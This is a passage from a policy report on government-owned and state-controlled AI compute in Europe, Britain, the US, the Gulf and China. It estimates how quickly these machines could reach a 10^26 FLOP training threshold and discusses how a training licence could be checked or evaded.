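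In January 2025 the government accepted a recommendation to expand the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. Its Compute Roadmap that July set a target of 420 "AI exaflops", exactly 20 times the 21 exaflops advertised for Isambard-AI. If both figures assume 8-bit numbers and sparsity, the target equals about 106,000 H100e, and a machine of that size could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 16 days. But makers of newer chips often advertise 4-bit speeds. If the target is counted in 4-bit speeds, about 21,000 Blackwells would meet it, and they would equal only half as many H100e as the 8-bit count implies. The capacity will probably also be spread over several sites.

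In January 2026 the government then announced £36 million to make the Cambridge site's AI capacity six times as large by the spring. Edinburgh is to get a £750 million national supercomputer, mainly for general science.

Edinburgh's experience is a good reason to leave such plans out of a count of existing compute. The previous government promised the city an £800 million exascale machine in 2023. After the 2024 election, the new government cancelled it, along with £500 million for the AIRR. It revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025 with the present budget.

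### What openness offers a licence check

These programmes are open by the standards of government computing. EuroHPC JU publishes the projects that win time in its calls, and the British government and the University of Bristol have publicised many of the projects on Isambard-AI. The most useful figure for an inspector would be the number of chip-hours each project received. JUPITER and Isambard-AI use the same chip, and performing 10^26 FLOP on it would take at least 14 million chip-hours at full 8-bit speed, or about 41 million at 34% of that speed. Isambard-AI can supply only about 48 million chip-hours a year. A complete list of allocations would therefore let anyone rule out nearly every project as too small, without seeing its code or data.

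A list of competition winners leaves out projects that got computing time by other routes, such as direct access for security and defence. It also shows the time a panel approved rather than the time a project used. Several allocations could contribute to the same model.

The annual audits at EuroHPC machines are closer to what an inspector needs, because they cover actual use. But they go to the governing board, and the regulation does not require anyone to publish them. They would also come too late to stop a training run. A run using all of JUPITER from 1 January could reach 10^26 FLOP at 8-bit precision by mid-March, more than ten months before the audit was due.

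Peer review happens early enough for a licence check, because applicants must describe their project and request computing time before they get access, much as a developer would when applying for a licence. Reviewers judge whether the science is good and whether the machine suits it, but EuroHPC JU could also have them refer any request above 14 million chip-hours to a regulator. This would add little work, since very few applicants ask for anything near that much.

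Governments outside Europe would be harder to convince. The audit reports on JUPITER go to a board that includes many states besides Germany, so a German project could not easily hide a huge run from its neighbours. An American or Chinese inspector would still have to trust an organisation that the EU funds and helps to govern. Isambard-AI's records do not have to go to any foreign body.

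## State-controlled companies in the Gulf and China

An EU regulation determines who owns JUPITER, but the owner of a large AI site in the Gulf is harder to identify because it is usually a company whose shareholders include a sovereign wealth fund, foreign investors or a member of the ruling family. Whether the state counts as the owner depends on who controls the company, and a share sale can change that even if the hardware stays the same. In China, state ownership is easier to establish but hard to add up, because it is spread across so many cities, universities and telecom companies.

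### Who controls G42

G42 is an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi that leads the largest AI projects in the United Arab Emirates. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. He controls the company, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

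Microsoft, the American investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala hold minority stakes. Mubadala got its stake in exchange for two of its technology companies, according to Khan's *UAE's Mubadala takes stake in Abu Dhabi AI firm Group 42*. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* names seven board members. Three hold senior public posts: the head of Mubadala, the chairman of Abu Dhabi's finance department and Sheikh Tahnoun. Two others come from Microsoft and Silver Lake.

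A sovereign wealth fund with a minority stake does not normally control a company, so a lawyer could reasonably class G42 as private. But G42's chairman is one of the most powerful officials in the country, and he would be well placed to arrange a training run on its machines if the government wanted one. For a training licence, it is safer to treat G42 as state-controlled.

The US export rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, July 2026) lets Emirati government agencies receive advanced chips without a licence. It doesn't extend this to state-owned corporations in general, but it approves G42 and its cloud business, Core42, by name. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the US government extends it, and to keep it they must either become American companies by then or apply again.

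That may be one reason G42 is looking for a buyer. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that G42's executives have held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake. After such a sale, most datasets would reclassify G42's machines as American and private, although they would still be in Abu Dhabi with the same staff.

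### Khazna and MGX

Khazna, which builds and runs data centres, was one of the two companies that Mubadala handed to G42. The Emirati telecom group e&, which is majority-owned by the federal government, later held 40% of Khazna. It sold that stake for $2.2 billion in a deal with G42 that valued Khazna at about $5.5 billion, according to MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders*. Khazna Data Centers' *Khazna welcomes MGX and Silver Lake as strategic minority investors* (2025) confirms that G42 remained the majority owner.

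MGX is an investment company that Mubadala and G42 founded in 2024, and Sheikh Tahnoun chairs it too. The best lead on its ownership is Ithildin's *MGX Fund Management Limited*, an anonymous dossier that contains a lot of speculation but cites a filing with the American securities regulator. According to the dossier, Mubadala and G42 each hold, through subsidiaries, between 50 and 75% of MGX's holding company, which is possible only if each holds exactly half. As Mubadala also owns part of G42, the state would then have more than half of the economic interest in MGX.

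MGX mostly buys shares in other companies, including OpenAI. A stake in OpenAI does not give MGX any of the chips OpenAI uses or access to its training records. But OpenAI is due to be the main user of G42's largest site, so MGX, a G42 affiliate, owns part of G42's most important tenant. The financial ties may grow, since Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that funds in the region were discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

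### Stargate UAE

In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the 5-gigawatt UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, with a first phase of 1 gigawatt, to be led by G42 with American partners. The first phase became known as Stargate UAE. The partners said G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

| Part of the site | Owner or holder | How certain |
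|---|---|---|
| Land | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| Buildings | Probably Khazna | Khazna announced their completion; its ownership is an inference |
| Chips | Not disclosed; perhaps G42 or Oracle | Unknown |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle | The partners' stated plan |
| Use | Mainly OpenAI | The partners' stated plan |

The most important unknowns about Stargate UAE are who is paying for the chips and who would keep them if the partnership ended. The project has a budget of $30 billion for 1 gigawatt. At current ratios of chips to power, that is $33,000 to $37,000 per H100e, close to the hardware cost per H100e of Colossus, so the budget probably includes the chips.

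By December 2026 the first two buildings were complete. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, puts their capacity at 200 megawatts, or 20% of Stargate UAE and 4% of the planned campus. Al-Ittihad's *«جي 42» تستكمل مرحلة إنشائية رئيسة في مجمّع الذكاء الاصطناعي الإماراتي الأميركي* (2026) describes this as the end of major construction stages. A finished building may not have its chips yet, so the 200 megawatts should count as built but not yet as working compute.

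The rest of the campus may never be built as the two presidents unveiled it. In September 2026 six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan after Iran fired missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbours. The attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The first phase was expected to go ahead with added protection, but the remaining 4 gigawatts would probably be spread across the country. Officials were also considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones, such as those for military data, inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

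Building halls inside mountains would make the sites harder to monitor from outside. Satellite images can show the cooling equipment and power lines of a large desert campus, but they show much less of an underground hall. Electricity could also limit the project. The full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

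### HUMAIN and the Public Investment Fund

HUMAIN is a clearer case of state control than G42. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), set it up in May 2025 and has paid for most of its growth. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both HUMAIN and the PIF.

Sources differ on whether PIF still owns all of HUMAIN. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes the company as owned by PIF, while Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a company blog, says that the oil company Aramco owns 49%. The difference has little effect on who controls HUMAIN, because the Saudi state and PIF together own more than 97% of Aramco.

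Private investors may later dilute the state's share of HUMAIN. According to Hancock, the company has begun preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive aims to list it in Riyadh and New York by 2029. PIF wants the companies it owns to rely less on state money. Once listed, HUMAIN would have to publish audited accounts, which would show how much it had spent on chips but not what anyone had trained on them.

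HUMAIN's targets are 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. Its known projects are much smaller:

- An expanded deal with Nvidia would add up to 84 megawatts, of which 50 are for an American customer that The National does not name. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives this as about 27,000 GPUs, with the first due in the last quarter of 2026.
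- HUMAIN and the Saudi developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).
- Al-Eqtisadiah's *"هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026) reports plans for a $2.5 billion fund, open to outside investors, to help finance another 250 megawatts.

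Two state loans signed in November 2026 show that planned computing capacity far exceeds the chips being bought. Nexithon Technologies reports that Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund will lend HUMAIN up to $293 million for chips that need about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could supply 1 gigawatt, or 40 times as much power. The 25 megawatts may be part of the Nvidia expansion, so adding the two could count the same chips twice.

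HUMAIN's working capacity is uncertain. Saudi Arabia had 467 megawatts of data centres of all kinds in early 2026, according to official figures that Hancock cites, but that total includes ordinary computing and other companies' sites. A better guide is the American approval in November 2025 for HUMAIN to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, equal to about 87,500 H100e. Some of those chips may not have arrived, and later approvals may have added more.

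### Gulf capacity in H100-equivalents

The ranges below use two ratios to convert power to H100e, except in the first row, which starts from the number of chips. HUMAIN's 27,000 GPUs for 84 megawatts work out to 3.1 kilowatts each, or about 800 H100e per megawatt if all are Blackwells. OpenAI's fleet had about 920 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2025.

| Project | Power | H100e | Status in late 2026 |
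|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi's government cloud | Not disclosed | about 10,000 | Operating |
| Stargate UAE, first buildings | 200 MW | 160,000–183,000 | Built; chips may not be running |
| HUMAIN's Nvidia expansion | 84 MW | 68,000–77,000 | Due from late 2026 |
| HUMAIN's target for 2030 | 1.9 GW | 1.5–1.7 million | Planned |
| Whole UAE campus | 5 GW | 4.0–4.6 million | Planned, under revision |

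The estimates for planned sites would be higher with newer chips. HUMAIN expects to install some of Nvidia's Rubin chips in 2027, each equivalent to nearly nine H100s. Epoch AI's much higher estimate of 20 million H100e for the UAE campus assumes chips from 2030.

Only the first row, the government cloud that Oracle operates, certainly describes working machines. CNAS lists the emirate's Department of Government Enablement as the cloud's owner and G42 as the provider of its infrastructure. With 10,000 H100e, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 170 days at 8-bit precision and 34% utilisation, just under the six-month limit of the absolute test.

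Once full of chips, Stargate UAE's first two buildings could do the same run in about ten days, or three weeks at 16-bit precision. They would have roughly four times as much computing power as El Capitan. Even the 34 megawatts of HUMAIN's Nvidia expansion that are not for the American customer could reach 10^26 FLOP in about nine weeks.

### American operators as a checkpoint

When the campus was announced, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that American companies would operate its data centres. The argument for this arrangement under a training licence is that it separates the cloud company from the customer, whereas a state that runs its own machine is both. An Emirati ministry that wanted to train a large model at a site Oracle runs would have to go through Oracle, which would hold the usage records. Oracle would also have strong reasons to obey American law, because most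 of its business, managers and chip suppliers are in the United States.

Oracle would be a less independent check on OpenAI. OpenAI is one of Oracle's largest customers, and the two are supposed to operate Stargate UAE together. Heim and colleagues warn about collusion in such close partnerships. American regulators could still demand the records, but checking a licence would require records produced by someone other than OpenAI.

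The main objection is that the operator is there under a contract, which a state that controls the landlord can end. Emirati authorities also control the site's electricity, its security and its staff's visas. They could let Oracle's lease run out, buy its share of the site or, in an emergency, order Oracle's engineers to leave.

The effect of removing the operator would depend on who owned the chips. If Oracle owned them, it would have a legal claim to take them back, but it could do little if the authorities blocked their export. If G42 owned them, it would need only a new team to run the machine. Oracle's staff could erase software and passwords before leaving, which might delay a training run by weeks. But G42 runs its own cloud business, so it has people who could probably get the site working again.

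The United States could then refuse to sell the UAE any more chips. The UAE wants 5 gigawatts of them, so the threat is serious and probably makes a sudden takeover unlikely. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) notes that the Gulf projects also depend on foreign partners such as OpenAI. But an embargo would be less useful for stopping a run that had already begun, because the existing chips would take years to become obsolete and the first two buildings could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in ten days.

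The July 2026 export rule also gives the UAE a simpler way to run advanced chips without an American operator. UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, can now import the chips without a licence. Some conditions still apply, but the rule does not require an American company to operate the machine. A ministry could therefore buy its own machine and run it in its own building, much as the US Energy Department does with Frontier.

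American ownership would be a stronger safeguard than American operation, because an owner chooses the operator. If an American company bought most of G42, a state shareholder could no longer replace the operator by itself, although the Emirati government could still seize the site. Amazon is building its own cloud region in Saudi Arabia, so HUMAIN would have no contract there to cancel. The region is expected to cost $5.3 billion, and ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026) says it is due to open in December 2026.

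None of this would do much to reassure China, for example, because an American operator reports to American regulators, and the United States and the UAE are close partners. If the two governments wanted to train a large model together in Abu Dhabi, the operator would be a weak check on either.

### The institutions behind LineShine

LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the Linpack ranking, is at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen. TOP500 credits the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center with building it. The two names appear to refer to one institution, since the centre's full Chinese title contains both. TOP500 describes the processor as a custom Chinese design but does not name its manufacturer.

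The designation "National" does not mean that the central government owns the centre. The science ministry approved the Shenzhen centre, but the centre is a public institution under the city government. LineShine is therefore very probably publicly owned, and its legal owner may be the city rather than a ministry in Beijing.

China has more than ten national supercomputing centres, which are run in different ways. Sun Yat-sen University runs the one in Guangzhou and Hunan University the one in Changsha. An inspector might therefore have to deal with a city, a province and a university to see the records of a few machines. The central government could presumably order any of them to cooperate or to refuse.

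These centres probably have only a small part of China's state-linked AI compute. LineShine and CNIS, whose owner is unclear, together have about 30,000 H100e.

### State telecom companies

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom have much more. The central government controls all three through their parent companies, but their main businesses are publicly listed, so they regularly publish figures on their computing power. In mid-2025 China Telecom reported about 43 exaflops of its own AI computing, China Mobile 33 and China Unicom 30. At 16-bit precision, the total of 106 exaflops equals about 107,000 H100e, or more than twice El Capitan.

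The three companies cannot use this computing power as one machine because it is spread over many sites. One of the largest single clusters is China Mobile's in Harbin, which opened in 2024 with more than 18,000 Chinese accelerators and 6.9 exaflops. It is equivalent to about 7,000 H100s and would take about 16 months to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP at 34% utilisation. Harbin fails the absolute test, although China Mobile has several times as much computing power in total.

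The published totals also mix different kinds of control. China Mobile's larger figure of 61 exaflops, from the same period, includes partners' machines connected to its platform. Counting all of it as state-owned would nearly double the true amount. The companies also do not always say whether their exaflops assume sparsity. If they do, the number of H100e could be half as large.

### Local-government centres and idle chips

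Many Chinese cities built their own AI computing centres between 2022 and 2024, hoping to attract companies and meet targets for digital investment. Typically, a city-owned company pays for the building and chips, and a contractor runs the centre and sells time on it. The city in practice owns the centre, but company records may list several layers of investment firms between the two.

Much of this capacity seems to be unused. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that, according to Chinese media, up to 80% of newly built computing resources were idle. In July 2025, Reuters reported that many centres were running at 20 to 30% of capacity. The two reports agree, but they may draw on the same few industry sources. It is also unclear whether they count chips as idle when they are unsold or when they are sold but barely used.

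Without a reliable total for these centres, the percentages cannot show how many chips are idle. They suggest that a Chinese state project could find spare capacity without taking computing time from other users, which American laboratories could not easily do. But the centres are idle partly because they are poor places to train a large model. Many are small, are far from their customers, or use several types of chip that do not work well together. A city with 2,000 idle accelerators no faster than Harbin's would need about 12 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

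### Private cloud companies and the national total

The private companies Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu own much of the remaining capacity and probably have China's best clusters for large models. The Chinese state can influence them in ways that shareholder lists do not show, through small stakes with special rights in some of their subsidiaries and a 2017 law that requires organisations to support national intelligence work. The companies could still check their customers under a domestic licence, as American cloud companies could.

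China's industry ministry put the country's AI computing at 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision in June 2025, or about 800,000 H100e. The three telecom companies had about 13% of that, and the rest belonged to private companies, local governments and others in unknown proportions. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had about a million H100e at the end of 2025. The similar total is weaker support for the ministry's figure than it looks, because Epoch AI rates chips at 8 bits and starts from sales, while the ministry relies on what data centres report. The ministry's figure could also omit smuggled chips and include older chips that few people would use for training.

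These estimates leave the state's share very uncertain. The telecom companies and the two supercomputers alone total roughly 137,000 H100e, more than the combined 113,000 of El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora at 16 bits. Local-government centres could add a great deal more. The telecom figures are also more than a year old, and all three companies were still expanding.

### The plan for a national computing network

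The Chinese government wants to connect this scattered capacity. In 2022 it launched "East Data, West Computing", a programme to build data centres at eight hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap electricity, and use them for work from the crowded east. In 2025 the industry ministry followed with a plan to link public computing centres across the country through common standards by 2028. A customer should eventually be able to find idle chips anywhere in China and send them a job through one system.

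This would put idle chips to use, but it would not combine them into a single supercomputer. During training, chips in a cluster constantly exchange results over very fast links. Centres hundreds of kilometres apart have slower connections, so a run spread over several would take longer unless its developers used methods that need less communication. The network suits many small jobs better than one job of 10^26 FLOP.

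The network could matter more for checking compliance with a training licence. To sell computing time across the country, it needs a list of what each centre has, what is free and who is using the rest. If the centres reported honestly, the ministry would have a fuller register of domestic compute than any foreign researcher has compiled, and could use it to find a city or company training a large model without a licence. Foreign governments would learn about the state's own runs only if the ministry shared the register.

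## Models that have been trained on public machines

Several governments own machines that could in theory exceed a licence threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The largest well-documented training run on a publicly owned machine used about a fifteenth of that. It produced Apertus, a language model that ETH Zurich and EPFL built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) on the centre's Alps supercomputer in Lugano. Most other models trained on public machines used far less compute.

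### Apertus

The Swiss team released Apertus in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that both were trained on 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, in 1,811 languages. Training the larger model used 2,048 to 4,096 of Alps's 10,752 GH200 chips and took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter for each token, gives 6.3 × 10^24, so the reported figure is plausible.

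Published figures for the chip time differ because they cover different work. EPFL's *Apertus*, the release announcement, gives over 10 million GPU hours, but that budget also covered research on other, more specialised models. The main run of the 70-billion-parameter model took about 6 million GPU hours, excluding failures, downtime and a slow start. The team estimates that repeating the run on a system in good working order would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU hours.

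These figures are enough to work out the utilisation. The run took about 449 billion FLOP per token, and at full scale each chip processed 723 tokens a second:

449 billion × 723 = 325 trillion FLOP/s, or 33% of the chip's 16-bit peak

Utilisation over the whole 90 days is only about 21%, because the estimate allows for restarts and other lost time. That figure is a better guide to when a run would finish than the 33%, which shows how fast the system trains when everything works.

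The team also tried 8-bit arithmetic, which in theory doubles the speed of these chips. They switched the smaller model to it after about 8 trillion tokens, and training ran 26% faster. After another 300 billion tokens the model's error rose noticeably, so they went back to 16 bits. They trained more stably at 8 bits in later work on a modified design. Even so, a public laboratory new to 8-bit training should probably not expect the halved training times that the chips' specifications suggest.

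Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that they trained the existing models further, on about 2 trillion more tokens for the larger one and 4 trillion for the smaller. By the same rule of thumb, that took around 10^24 FLOP in total, about a sixth of the original run. The next full version, Apertus 2.0, is due in 2027, according to the press article *One year on*.

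### The trillion-parameter tests on Frontier

Researchers at Oak Ridge tried much larger models on Frontier, but only to see how fast they would train. Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, measured utilisation at three sizes:

| Parameters | Utilisation |
|---|---|
| 22 billion | 38.4% |
| 175 billion | 36.1% |
| 1 trillion | 32.0% |

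The trillion-parameter speed test lasted ten training steps, so it did not produce a usable model. The largest tests used 1,536 of Frontier's accelerators, or 4% of the machine. (The paper gives 3,072 GPUs because each accelerator contains two.)

Dash and colleagues estimate that training such a model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. At the speed they measured, this would take about 295 days on all of Frontier, or 20 years on the part they used. The tests are good evidence that Frontier can run a model of this size efficiently, but only weakly suggest that it could finish training one.

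### Smaller runs in Europe and at Argonne

Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, has a similar record. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs by a team at Intel, which makes the machine's chips. The team trained two small models on 4 trillion tokens each. The larger has 6.9 billion parameters but saves computation by using only 1.3 billion for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. The team also began training models of up to 220 billion parameters but stopped each after 100 billion tokens, because they only wanted to show that their software could handle the size. When they spread the largest over 6,144 GPUs, about a tenth of Aurora, each GPU was still around 90% as efficient as in a small group.

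*Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) describes a project that trained models on JUPITER to recognise structures in images of brain tissue. The project used 9.42 × 10^22 FLOP in total and at most 256 chips at a time. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) describes how another team used JUPITER for a model of the atmosphere with up to 2.4 billion parameters.

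Lucie, a language model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on France's national supercomputer Jean Zay over about three months. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) puts the training at 574,564 GPU hours, roughly 5% of what the machine's H100s can supply in a year.

| Project | Machine | Chips used | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Alps | up to 4,096 | 6.7 × 10^24 |
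| Lucie 7B | Jean Zay | about 260 on average | 10^23 |
| Brain-image models | JUPITER | up to 256 | 9 × 10^22 |
| Intel's 6.9-billion model | Aurora | 1,536 | 3 × 10^22 |

The totals for Lucie and Intel's model are estimates from the rule of thumb. Lucie's total suggests a utilisation of only about 5% of the chips' 16-bit peak, and the brain-image project's published figures imply about 8%. Reaching 35% takes effort, and small research teams may have little time to tune their software. Some of their work may also need higher precision.

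*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a 22-billion-parameter model covering all 24 official EU languages, may be the European project closest to Apertus in size. An earlier EuroLLM model was trained on about 4 trillion tokens using MareNostrum 5, a EuroHPC machine in Barcelona. If EuroLLM-22B used the same number of tokens, its training took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of Apertus's total.

European teams often combine computing time and funding from several sources. *It's All Training* (2026), a language-model project, had time on MareNostrum 5 through a EuroHPC call for very large projects, two French allocations, and money from a German innovation agency. No single operator would have seen all of its computing. This hardly matters for licensing a project of this size, but for a larger one, a regulator would have to add up allocations across countries.

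Isambard-AI has been fully open only since July 2025. A run the size of Apertus would occupy the whole machine for about six weeks.

### Running a company's model

A public machine can also run a model that a company has already trained. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that Venado, which has the same type of chip as Alps, was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the machine. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* says the company worked with Microsoft on the deployment.

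Running a model does not change its parameters, so a licence for training runs would not cover it. An inspector who saw only that thousands of chips were busy might still mistake running a model for training one.

A state that holds a company's model could also train it further, starting from the result of a much larger run. The additional training can be small compared with the original, as it was for Apertus 1.5. A licence that counted only the new FLOP could miss a state that reached the frontier this way. Los Alamos describes only running OpenAI's model, and OpenAI would presumably object to anything more.

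### The gap to commercial runs

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is five times the licence threshold and 74 times the compute for Apertus. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI finds that the compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has continued, the largest run by December 2026 took around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 700 times as much as Apertus. This figure is extrapolated because leading developers now rarely publish their training compute.

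Commercial sites could also repeat the Swiss Apertus run quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that the largest site at the end of 2025 could do more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month at 16-bit precision. That equals about 60 runs the size of Apertus, or two a day. Lee expected Colossus 2 to more than double this capacity by the end of 2026.

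The models also differ in ability. On a test of software tool use, Xu and colleagues report 70.1% for the larger Apertus 1.5, just below the 71.6% of Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024. One test is weak evidence of overall ability, but this result is consistent with a gap of well over a year. The Swiss team did not set out to close that gap. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, said in CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The record therefore shows what public institutions have chosen to train with the time they were given, and a determined government might manage far more.

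### How long 10^26 FLOP would take

The time for a run of a given size follows from the formula for training compute:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation)

JUPITER has 23,536 chips. Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, give its 16-bit peak as 23,300 petaflops, which matches 990 trillion operations per second for each chip. At 35% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP would take:

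10^26 ÷ (23,536 × 990 trillion × 0.35) = 12.3 million seconds, or 142 days

The table repeats the calculation for other machines at 16-bit precision. Its last column uses the 21% that Apertus would achieve over a whole run. The bottom two rows are for systems with 100,000 chips, the size planned for Solstice. Raffi and colleagues' figure for a rack of Nvidia's newest Blackwells comes to 5 petaflops per chip, which appears to assume sparsity, so the table uses half that.

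| Machine | Days at 35% utilisation | Days at 21% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 225 | 375 |
| JUPITER | 142 | 237 |
| El Capitan | 75 | 125 |
| 100,000 H100s | 33 | 56 |
| 100,000 Blackwells | 13 | 22 |

El Capitan could finish within six months even at the lower utilisation, but Frontier could not do so even at the higher one. JUPITER would have to sustain at least 27% utilisation for five or six months, which is more than the Swiss team expects if it repeats its own run. The 4,096 chips that trained Apertus would need 3.7 years.

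Training at 8 bits could shorten these times on JUPITER and El Capitan. With the 26% gain the Swiss team measured, JUPITER would take 112 days instead of 142. A system with 100,000 modern chips would be fast enough that neither precision nor utilisation would affect whether it could pass the threshold within six months.

### What a government could change by order

Other users are the most obvious obstacle to such a run, because public machines serve many scientists and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take all of JUPITER for 39% of a year. But setting chips aside is a routine administrative step. For Apertus, CSCS reserved about 1,500 of Alps's nodes, which hold more than half of the chips counted here, and it could reassign more nodes from other communities by relabelling them in its management software. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli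 and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff did this temporarily to speed up training before a release deadline.

The US Energy Department could give a similar instruction for Frontier or El Capitan. Germany controls only half of the computing time on JUPITER and would need EuroHPC JU's consent for the rest. Even a large approved project may not get the whole machine. The atmosphere team could use about 5,200 of JUPITER's 5,884 nodes, perhaps because the system was still being completed.

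Clearing other jobs off the machine would also speed up the run. Raffi and colleagues built a benchmark that imitates the communication between chips during training, and ran it on up to 2,400 GPUs, alone and alongside other jobs. They conclude that measurements of a job running alone can be misleading, because jobs on a shared machine compete for the same network.

Scientific computing centres usually stop a job after a set period so that others get a turn, but these limits do little to prevent long training runs. CSCS raised the limit for Apertus to 48 hours and did not need to remove it, because the training program saved its progress regularly and each job queued the next, which continued from the last saved copy. An operator can also change the limit in its scheduling software whenever the owner asks. A 142-day run on JUPITER under the same 48-hour limit would appear in the records as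 at least 71 separate jobs, so an inspector who checked each job against a threshold would miss the run.

A government could also relax the rules on data. The Swiss team used only openly available text and excluded websites that had blocked AI companies' crawlers, including text collected before the block. This removed 8% of one large English dataset and 4% of a multilingual one. A state project could ignore these blocks, after a change in the law where necessary, but it would gain little text.

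### What an order would not solve

Keeping thousands of chips working together for months is harder than reserving them. The Swiss team expected a failure every few hours at full scale. If JUPITER's chips failed at the same rate, a run on the whole machine would have a failure roughly every half hour to an hour. Each failure loses the work done since the last saved copy, plus the time it takes to restart.

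Coles and colleagues describe many separate faults they had to fix. A bug in the operating system crashed nodes, and a faulty Nvidia compiler made large jobs fail almost every time they started. Cached files filled memory that the GPUs needed. Shared storage was too erratic, so the team moved the training data to faster drives. Some network messages travelled in the wrong priority class and arrived late when traffic was heavy, which slowed every chip that was waiting for them. CSCS needed its suppliers' help with several of these problems. A minister's order cannot speed up such repairs much, and a foreign supplier could refuse to help with a run that broke an international agreement.

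All this training used Nvidia chips, which most training software is written for. Frontier and El Capitan use AMD's chips, and Aurora uses Intel's. To run standard training software on Frontier, Dash and colleagues had to translate code from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, build some components in advance because the usual method failed, and get versions of missing libraries from AMD's developers. For Aurora, Intel wrote its own training library, whose custom code for mixture-of-experts models made training up to 1.7 times as fast as with the standard software. AMD's software has improved since 2023, and a new project could build on the existing ports.

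Training on a whole machine is also difficult because the batch, the text a model learns from in each training step, can become too large. In the trillion-parameter tests, the batch grew in proportion to the number of chips. Using the same method on all of Frontier would require nearly 500 million tokens per step, about 30 times the largest batch that Dash and colleagues knew of in an openly published model. Very large batches can make training go wrong, while smaller ones leave chips idle. Commercial developers have since trained on far more chips than the Oak Ridge team used, so solutions exist, but companies keep many of the details secret.

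Raw text is probably not the main constraint. A model that uses a trillion parameters for every token would pass 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, only slightly more than Apertus was trained on. Good examples for the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems, are scarcer, and companies with millions of users have an advantage in getting them. Collecting data can also attract attention. When researchers at CSCS contacted huge numbers of websites to check whether they allowed AI crawlers, outside internet providers sent alerts because the traffic looked like a cyberattack.

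People with the right experience may be the scarcest resource. *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026) credits a large team at CSCS, working closely with HPE and Nvidia, for the machine behind Apertus, and the model's technical report names more than a hundred people. Few people who have completed a training run of 10^26 FLOP work for governments. The United States and China could recruit or commandeer such staff from companies on their own territory, along with the companies' software and data. Switzerland and Germany would mostly have to train their own staff or hire from abroad, which could take longer than the run itself.

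## What laws and official positions say about checking state compute

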